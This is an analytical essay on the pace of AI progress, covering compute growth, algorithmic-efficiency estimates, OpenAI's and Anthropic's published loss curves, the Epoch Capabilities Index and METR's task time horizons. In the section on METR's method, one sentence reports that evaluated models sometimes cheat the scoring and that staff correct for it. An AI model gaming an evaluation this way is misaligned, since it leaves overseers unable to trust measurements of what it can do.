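A fall in share prices would slow the growth of computing power much only if it made companies cut spending sharply, because the chips they already own would keep running. Epoch AI's estimates imply that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If they buy 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, the total will reach about 53 million. The table shows roughly how much that total would grow in 2027 at different levels of spending, if chips keep improving at the current rate and nobody retires old ones.

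| Spending in 2027, compared with 2026 | Growth in the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| 70% higher (recent trend) | 2.6× |
| Unchanged | 1.9× |
| Half | 1.5× |
| One-tenth | 1.1× |

Even if spending halved, the world would have about 50% more AI compute a year later, and the leading labs could rent a larger share of it. A stock-market fall would therefore stop the growth of the largest training runs only if it led to deep spending cuts lasting more than a year, although milder cuts would slow that growth. An individual lab is more exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and a lab that lost its lenders' confidence could run short while the rest of the industry kept expanding.

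### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

If growth in compute slows, better algorithms might make up for it, but researchers can't measure their contribution directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it to the way economists measure productivity. In its simplest form, capability = A × training compute, where A, the quality of the algorithms, is whatever compute doesn't explain. Any mistake about compute therefore makes the estimate of A wrong too.

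The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a formula to hundreds of past models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year and about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, measured how quickly later models match an existing level of capability with less compute, and estimated a far higher rate, perhaps 60-fold a year. It had to leave out closed models without good compute estimates. Its rate also describes how fast others catch up, which can be much faster than the frontier advances.

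A more direct method is to remove innovations from a model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for the main innovations of the period. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the innovations combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding generous estimates for untested innovations brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

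### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from innovations that help more as compute grows. The main one is replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest loss target and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

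Such a gap opens up when two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. If the old design's exponent is a₁ and the new one's is a₂, the new design's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

With invented exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, the advantage grows as C^0.2, where C is compute, so using a thousand times the compute makes the advantage about four times as large. If the exponents are equal, the advantage stays constant.

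Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute used in 2023 and credited the transformer with a 352-fold gain in training efficiency. They credited the Chinchilla method of dividing compute between model size and training data with a 3.7-fold gain. Smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold. At the small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress of the period might amount to only a 20-fold gain.

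The measured rate of progress depends on which design the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

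This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. Careful tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The 2024 study, which fitted data on past models, found negligible changes in the exponents, and Gundlach and colleagues found almost no change from post-2017 improvements to transformers. Their results show that the benefit of one big design change depended on scale, but are weaker evidence about the improvements labs are making now, which include RL methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not study.

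If present gains do depend on scale, slower growth in compute would slow progress directly and also reduce the gains from new algorithms. Labs might also overlook good ideas that look useless in small experiments. Ho and colleagues make a related point about capability scores. Their estimate assumes that new algorithms raise capability equally at every level of compute, but a scale-dependent improvement would help most in the biggest runs.

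Davidson thinks the damage would be small, because companies probably compare this year's algorithms with last year's, not with those of 2012. In an invented example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so efficiency improved about 3.3 times. With compute held at the 2025 level, the gain might have been 2.5 times. The argument is more reassuring about yearly figures than about long-run trends like the 22,000-fold one. Only the labs have the data to replace the invented numbers.

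Slower growth in compute would still matter. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their product grows 15-fold a year. If compute grew only 2.5- to 3-fold and efficiency 2.5-fold, the product would grow 6- to 7.5-fold. On the logarithmic scale that scaling laws use, that is about 30% slower.

### What the inputs buy

None of these records measures how useful the resulting models are. GPT-4.5 disappointed OpenAI despite its much larger pretraining run. Spending is also an unreliable guide to compute, since chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Better software lets the same chips do more useful work. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

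Ranking models by compute alone can also put them in the wrong order. By McCandlish's account, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, yet many of them outperform that older model.

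## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves show

OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November 2026, as part of a proposal that labs agree on common limits to loss, and Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Before then, people had argued for two years about whether pretraining had stalled, but they had not seen the labs' own loss figures. Readers can now check some of the claims from 2024 and 2025 against the two curves.

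### The "wall" of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from bigger pretraining runs had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the press reports by posting that there was no wall. At the NeurIPS research conference that December, Sutskever said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because computing power keeps growing but the amount of text on the internet does not.

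The press reports described products that had disappointed their makers, while Sutskever's argument was about the supply of data. Neither included a loss figure, so nobody outside the labs could tell whether the scaling law had failed or the results weren't worth the money.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a cool reception. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and considered this "a big disaster". Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the usual nickname for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also the smaller model.

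Yet GPT-4.5 may have been about as good as expected for its size. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared it with the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, so differences between them should come mostly from compute rather than better methods. tmychow fitted benchmark scores to compute across the eight to estimate how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it. If that is right, scaling up pretraining still improved models as much as it used to, but labs had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement.

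GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and seemed to confirm the gloomier view. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 labs typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on all later training. Reasoning training then made the later stage so effective that a lab could cut pretraining about tenfold and still match the old performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

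That explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't train GPT-4.5 itself to reason. Epoch AI attributes this to time pressure. RL on a very large model is slow and takes many experiments, as well as training tasks that OpenAI had not yet collected. Anthropic was ahead in coding, so OpenAI did as much RL as it could on a smaller model.

Many people still took the result as a sign that progress was running out. According to *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment*, people in Washington were quickly concluding that GPT-5 had failed and that AI would not get much better, although GPT-5's reasoning versions were the best models of their kind. Epoch AI argued instead that the next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because RL could not keep growing so rapidly for much longer and OpenAI was still adding chips.

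### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* shows that the GPT-4.5 team already relied on held-out internal code for testing in 2025, because public benchmarks had leaked into training data. This makes it less likely that OpenAI chose the test because its 2026 models do well on it.

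The table combines figures that overfeed.news took from OpenAI's post with those that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan assembled.

| Model | Released | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 2.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 2.5 |
| First model with major mathematical results | 2026 | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

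The flat stretch lasted until the end of 2025. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2, released that December, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, and that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 then had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the 2026 improvement only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year or so earlier with a model it withdrew. GPT-6.2 had a lower loss than either, and an unreleased model has a lower loss still.

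The points in the flat stretch are probably not independent. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share much the same pretraining, their points are level because OpenAI reused a base model, not because it tried and failed three times to train a better one.

GPT-4.5 is the exception, because OpenAI did try with that model. It used roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. The 2020 scaling formula, which has an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, predicts a fall of about 0.10. A formula with an exponent of 0.178 and a floor predicts a fall of a third of GPT-4's loss above the floor. GPT-4.5's result would match that prediction if the floor were about 0.81, but OpenAI has since trained a model that reaches 0.76. If the true floor is no higher than that, ten times the compute should have lowered the loss by at least 0.05.

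By this rough calculation, GPT-4.5 improved by at most two-thirds of the expected amount, which contradicts tmychow's finding that it was on trend. I would not rely heavily on either result.

 tmychow's depends on benchmarks and on another company's models, and the loss calculation borrows exponents that researchers fitted to ordinary text, not to OpenAI's code. A richer supply of code in the training data could also have lowered the floor between 2025 and 2026.

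Pachocki cares most about which abilities appear at each level of loss. OpenAI's major results in mathematics began with the model at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.693 is a perplexity of exactly 2, meaning the model would be as uncertain about the next token of OpenAI's code as about a coin toss, but nothing in the mathematics of loss makes that a special threshold. Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which level applies here too. Pachocki matched 0.76 to mathematics only after the results appeared, and one such match is weak evidence that something comparable will happen at the next level, particularly as abilities can jump while loss falls smoothly.

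### A break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data, leaving out the company's unreleased model. In the fit, the lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The direction of the change is clear enough, but the figure of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. Only a handful of models came after the break. The earlier line also covers two very different periods, since loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then by almost nothing from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A line that started at GPT-4 would be nearly flat, which would make the acceleration look enormous. But the drop from GPT-3.5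 to GPT-4 took little more than a year at most, so OpenAI's loss had fallen at roughly half the 2026 pace before, and possibly faster.

However, diminishing returns make a fall of 0.1 in 2026 a bigger achievement than the same fall in 2023. A straight-line fit doesn't account for this, so if anything it understates how much OpenAI's effort or efficiency increased.

Release dates also add some noise, because labs hold finished models back for varying lengths of time. OpenAI, for example, spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If OpenAI shortened those delays in 2026, its models would appear closer together on the chart and the line would steepen, even if the pace of research hadn't changed.

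### Two years of work at once

Four days after OpenAI's post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offered a deflationary explanation of the break. It starts from two things that were public before the data came out. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud's date matches METR's break.

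gw then counts the months. Five or six passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest runs take three or four. That leaves room for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then scale up a few times in overlapping runs, using chips that had piled up in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

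A rough calculation is consistent with this idea. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, while the loss of its base models barely changed. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, then by the end of 2025 OpenAI could have trained a model with about 150 times as much effective compute as two years earlier. Under the 2020 formula, that increase would lower a loss of 0.90 to 0.70, below the 0.76 that OpenAI reached.

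At the rate of improvement OpenAI got from GPT-4.5, however, 150 times the compute would bring the loss down only to about 0.83. The backlog can therefore account for the whole fall only if something had gone wrong with GPT-4.5 and OpenAI later fixed it, or if better data also contributed. gw's account includes such a fix, so it is consistent, but the fix has to explain much of the fall.

Another possibility is that AI had started to speed up OpenAI's research. We can't tell from the loss curve, because either this or a backlog would produce a steep fall in 2026. The curves would differ only later, once the backlog ran out.

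### Could the measurement be at fault?

Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but says it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small.

A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll because every model predicted the same text. An unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores in the same direction and leave the differences between models mostly intact. The bigger problem is that the sample consists of one company's code, and a model could get much better at predicting it without getting much better at anything else.

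Ord also pointed out that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this from 19 open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov measured their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only text newer than the models' training data. Scores on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. This suggests models that predict code better usually predict prose better too, but one lab could still have shifted its training towards code in a particular year. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the same curve for ordinary text.

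The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a separate problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to another, o200k. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and the model's loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96, and will wrongly appear worse. Dividing the total by something that doesn't change, such as the number of characters, avoids this problem, but it is not clear whether OpenAI did so.

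In this hypothetical case, the tokenizer switch would hide an improvement of about 0.05, more than the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could therefore be an artifact of the switch, and GPT-4.5's shortfall would need to be recalculated. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

### Anthropic's curve

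Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a curve running from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

Techkoll reports that METR updated its analysis after seeing Anthropic's data and found that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

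The two curves don't show which lab has the better base model, because each lab tests on its own code, and a tidy, repetitive codebase gives lower losses than a messy one. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan thinks only the slopes are comparable. Even comparing slopes requires care, because the same improvement can lower loss more on a sample with more reducible loss. Comparing each lab with its own past, as METR's ratio does, is safer.

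Anthropic's loss curve also has a flat stretch. The models known as Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, have nearly the same loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The similar losses also support Ord's earlier comparison of 3.6 and 3.7, which assumed that Anthropic had developed one from the other.

### How much loss leaves out

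Kaplan's first objection to loss is that it misses the RL stage. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan's other two objections, which are mainly to such limits, are that labs could evade them and would shift their effort to RL, which Kaplan considers riskier.

A lab can change its training or the test format so that the reported loss gets worse while the model does not. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. OpenAI had no reason to do anything like this with past models. If limits were based on loss, labs would have a reason, and later points on the curve would be harder to trust than those published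 so far.

Ivanov also estimated how much progress does not show up in a loss curve. Using the same 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the scores of the best open models rose by 13.3 points a year. About 52% of the pace would therefore have remained if pretraining loss had not improved, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

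That share may differ at the leading labs. OpenAI's 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with almost no change in loss. Reasoning training was new then, and its first gains were probably the easiest. Loss can also change without a matching change in capability, since the early 2026 break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in the capability scores.

### The slowdown and its end

OpenAI's pretraining slowed down between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. People who said it had hit a wall were right about the slowdown. Raschka's 2025 claim that pretraining was not plateauing was wrong about the models OpenAI was releasing at the time, unless the change of tokenizer hid much of the improvement.

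The common explanations for the slowdown fit the evidence less well. If the scaling law had failed, or if the internet had run out of useful text, other labs' losses should have stopped falling too, since they draw on much the same internet. But Anthropic's loss kept falling. OpenAI's loss later fell by more than 0.1 within a year, which would have been impossible if 0.90 had been close to the lowest achievable loss. Epoch AI's explanation, that OpenAI found something cheaper to scale and put off scaling pretraining for a while, fits better. GPT-4.5, the one large pretraining attempt in that period, did lower the loss, though perhaps by less than it should have.

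If the lower losses of 2026 reflect bigger runs, Epoch AI was also right in September 2025 to expect pretraining runs to grow again. It reasoned from public information that RL could not keep growing at its early rate and that new data centers were on the way. It did not predict how far the loss would fall or in which month.

Any estimate of when OpenAI will reach Pachocki's next range depends almost entirely on which past trend one extends. The table starts from the model at 0.76, which it dates to autumn 2026.

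| Pace | Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.68–0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 to 6 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | about 0.04 | 1.5 to 2 years |
| METR's trend for 2022–2025 | 0.022 | 2.7 to 3.6 years |

If gw is right, the middle row is the best guide, because it spreads the backlog over the years in which OpenAI built it up. The first row is right only if the 2026 pace continues after the backlog is used up. OpenAI's base models of early 2027 should begin to show which row is more accurate. By spring, loss would be close to 0.70 at the recent pace and around 0.74 at the average pace.

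## What capability scores and task-length measurements show

Pretraining loss is measured before a model's reasoning training, so it can't show how good the finished model is. Researchers have to test finished models on tasks to learn that. The two best-known measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Both show progress speeding up since 2024, and the two speed-ups are now about the same size. But the ECI shows nothing unusual in early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply.

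### One scale for models and tests

Under the ECI formula, a model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. As an invented example, suppose a reading test and a mathematics test both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the reading test and model B scores 88%, so B's capability is 2 units above A's. B scores 50% on the mathematics test, which A never took. The mathematics test must therefore be 2 units harder than the reading test, and A would be expected to score 12% on it. Real scores are less consistent, so the fitted values match them only approximately.

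The scale has no natural zero or unit. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves all predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Only differences between models are meaningful. On this original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

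Another formula would stretch some parts of the ECI scale and squeeze others, so the fairly straight rise in scores is partly a product of the method. A sharp change of slope at a particular date is harder to attribute to the formula.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI dates such a change to April 2024, after which the best ECI score grew about 90% faster than in the two years before. It also found that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, and Epoch AI notes that the labs were focusing more on reinforcement learning at the time.

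The scores are better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up. The best score rose from 127.3 in April 2024 (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) to 154.0 in November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro), or nearly 17 points a year. The earlier pace was about 10 points a year if measured from DeepMind's Gopher, in December 2021, but only about 4 if measured from GPT-3.5, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022. The older scores are very uncertain, and the interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110.

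The extra growth was also uneven. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024, so more than half of the 27-point gain came in the first eight months. Over the next eleven months, the best score rose at about 13 points a year. It seems to have leapt when reasoning models arrived and then risen only somewhat faster than before, although the individual scores are too uncertain to rule out a steady climb.

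nostalgebraist argues that the industry's break in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Epoch AI's scores give these rates for the two companies' leading models:

| Company | Until mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2) | 2 points a year | 15 points a year |
| Anthropic (Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5) | 11 points a year | 14 points a year |

OpenAI's first figure is probably too low, since GPT-4's score could be off by several points, and nostalgebraist estimates that the company's pace roughly doubled. But Anthropic's pace clearly changed much less in 2024. An industry-wide record tracks whichever company is ahead, so a change at one lab can look like a change in the whole field.

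According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's own rate of improvement jumped in late 2025, and by November 2026 it had taken the lead and was improving faster than OpenAI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports a similar doubling of pace on Anthropic's internal version of the index. nostalgebraist argues that each lab sped up once. Multiplying the two increases together would wrongly suggest that the frontier is moving four times as fast as it did in 2023.

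### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would.

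The AI model then gets six attempts at each task, with tools for running code. METR's staff look for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring, and correct the results. Finally, a program fits an S-curve to the successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The program fits h and β to the results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

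GPT-5 makes a useful example because METR published two points on its curve. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported at the time. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.81, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
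| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The model fails at some tasks that take a person a few minutes and completes some that take a working day. A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and the odds vary from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

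METR (2026) warned in January that a horizon of X hours does not mean a model can be trusted with any task shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Extending GPT-5's curve puts its 98% horizon at about one minute. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure that range accurately, but the extrapolation shows how much shorter the horizon becomes when work requires high reliability.

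The human times also describe people new to the work. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't equal a day's work by an experienced employee.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original paper, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If d is the doubling time in months, yearly growth is 2^(12/d):

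| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× |
| 3.6 months | 10× | about 100× |

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or at least one every 4.2 months. This is a rough check because the tasks changed, but the result is in the right range.

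On a logarithmic chart, a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 makes the line about 94% steeper, close to the 90% speed-up in the ECI. We would expect this similarity given Ho and colleagues' conversion between the two measures. They fitted it on about 60% of the models with known horizons and checked it on the others, where it explained 85% of the variation. Much of the fall in doubling time may therefore reflect the 2024 acceleration, which has become clearer with data from newer models, rather than a further acceleration.

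*METR Time Horizons*, the post that first described time horizons as growing tenfold a year, predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of the labs' computing budgets. As of November 2026, it had not slowed.

### How solid the trend is

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

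The two results are compatible because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it does change the slope. In ErnestScribbler's example, which only METR has the data to check, METR assigns its best people to the hardest tasks. Their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the horizons of recent models, so the true doubling time would be even shorter than the measured one.

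Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned another assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Fithian estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty did rise this way over most of the range, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

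Frontier models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and o1 had one of about 46 minutes in December 2024. Models since o1 have been on the harder stretch, yet their horizons have grown faster. If anything, Fithian's correction makes the recent acceleration look more impressive.

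### What has become harder to measure

A test suite can measure a model's limits only if they fall within the range of difficulty it covers. Few tasks in METR's older set take a person longer than a day, and since May 2026 METR has called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an early sign of this problem in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top takes more than a year.

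With so few informative tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected an error in its fitting program. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less, so it also reduced the estimated rate of growth.

Paying skilled people to spend days on each of the new, longer tasks, several times over, is slow and expensive. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, most of the human times in the new set are therefore estimates. The 27-hour figure depends on how accurately METR's researchers can estimate how long a task would take a person.

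METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", but METR judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

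Those results suggest that models are improving at judgment from a lower starting point. The results are not enough to estimate a doubling time, because there are too few tasks and no automatic way to score them. The horizon trend describes work whose results a program can check. RL is also easiest on such work, so models are likely to improve fastest there. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on assignments from its own staff than on METR's original tasks.

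### The statistical case for a plateau

An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off, so the two are hard to tell apart from the early part alone. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as exponential growth.

They took 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted

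horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

where γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The inflection point, where growth in hours per month is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. METR had said that its own S-curve fits put the inflection far in the future. The new curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

The second part of the argument explains why progress might look exponential for years and then stop. Ge and colleagues treat capability as a product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Their theorem covers k such curves with evenly spaced inflection points:

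f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time and α is the gap between one inflection point and the next. Suppose there are three technologies, and each doubles its contribution every year until it matures. While all three are young, capability grows eightfold a year. Once the first matures it grows fourfold, then twofold, and after the third it levels off. The theorem makes this exact for S-curves. Growth is exponential before the first inflection point, continues at an ever lower rate until the last one, and then has at most a factor of four left to go.

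Ge and colleagues propose that AI progress comes from two technologies, base models and reasoning. They fit a curve to each and estimate that the inflection point, after which gains slow, was 21 November 2024 for base models and is 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning arrived just in time to mask the slowdown in base models, and masking the slowdown in reasoning would take another breakthrough.

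### How the plateau has held up

The evidence for the single S-curve was weak. Ge and colleagues measured its accuracy on the same 15 points they had used to fit it, and the curve has three adjustable parameters, one more than METR's exponential. They acknowledged both limitations and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make their own forecast.

The way they measured error matters more. They squared the error in the raw horizon, while METR fits its line to logarithms. A curve that is 10% too low has a squared error of about 188 for a model with a horizon of 137 minutes, but only 0.25 for a model with a horizon of 5 minutes. The few newest models therefore determine nearly the whole curve, and models from 2019 to 2023 have almost no effect on it. METR's exponential was also bound to fit worse by this measure, because METR had chosen it to fit well by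 a different one.

METR gives another reason to distrust such fits. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, tiny changes in them can produce very different ceilings. A predicted ceiling a few hours higher is therefore unconvincing, but a good exponential fit is also poor evidence that no ceiling exists.

Later models provide a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured a horizon of 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. A curve that fits both closely and has its inflection point on 6 June must have been near those values on that date, so its ceiling was between about 3 and 3.7 hours.

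Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, at 4 hours 50 minutes. METR published this result seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's 15 models did not include Opus 4.5. Eleven days after that date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. Even the bottom of its wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is more than seven times the ceiling, though it is based on a different set of tasks.

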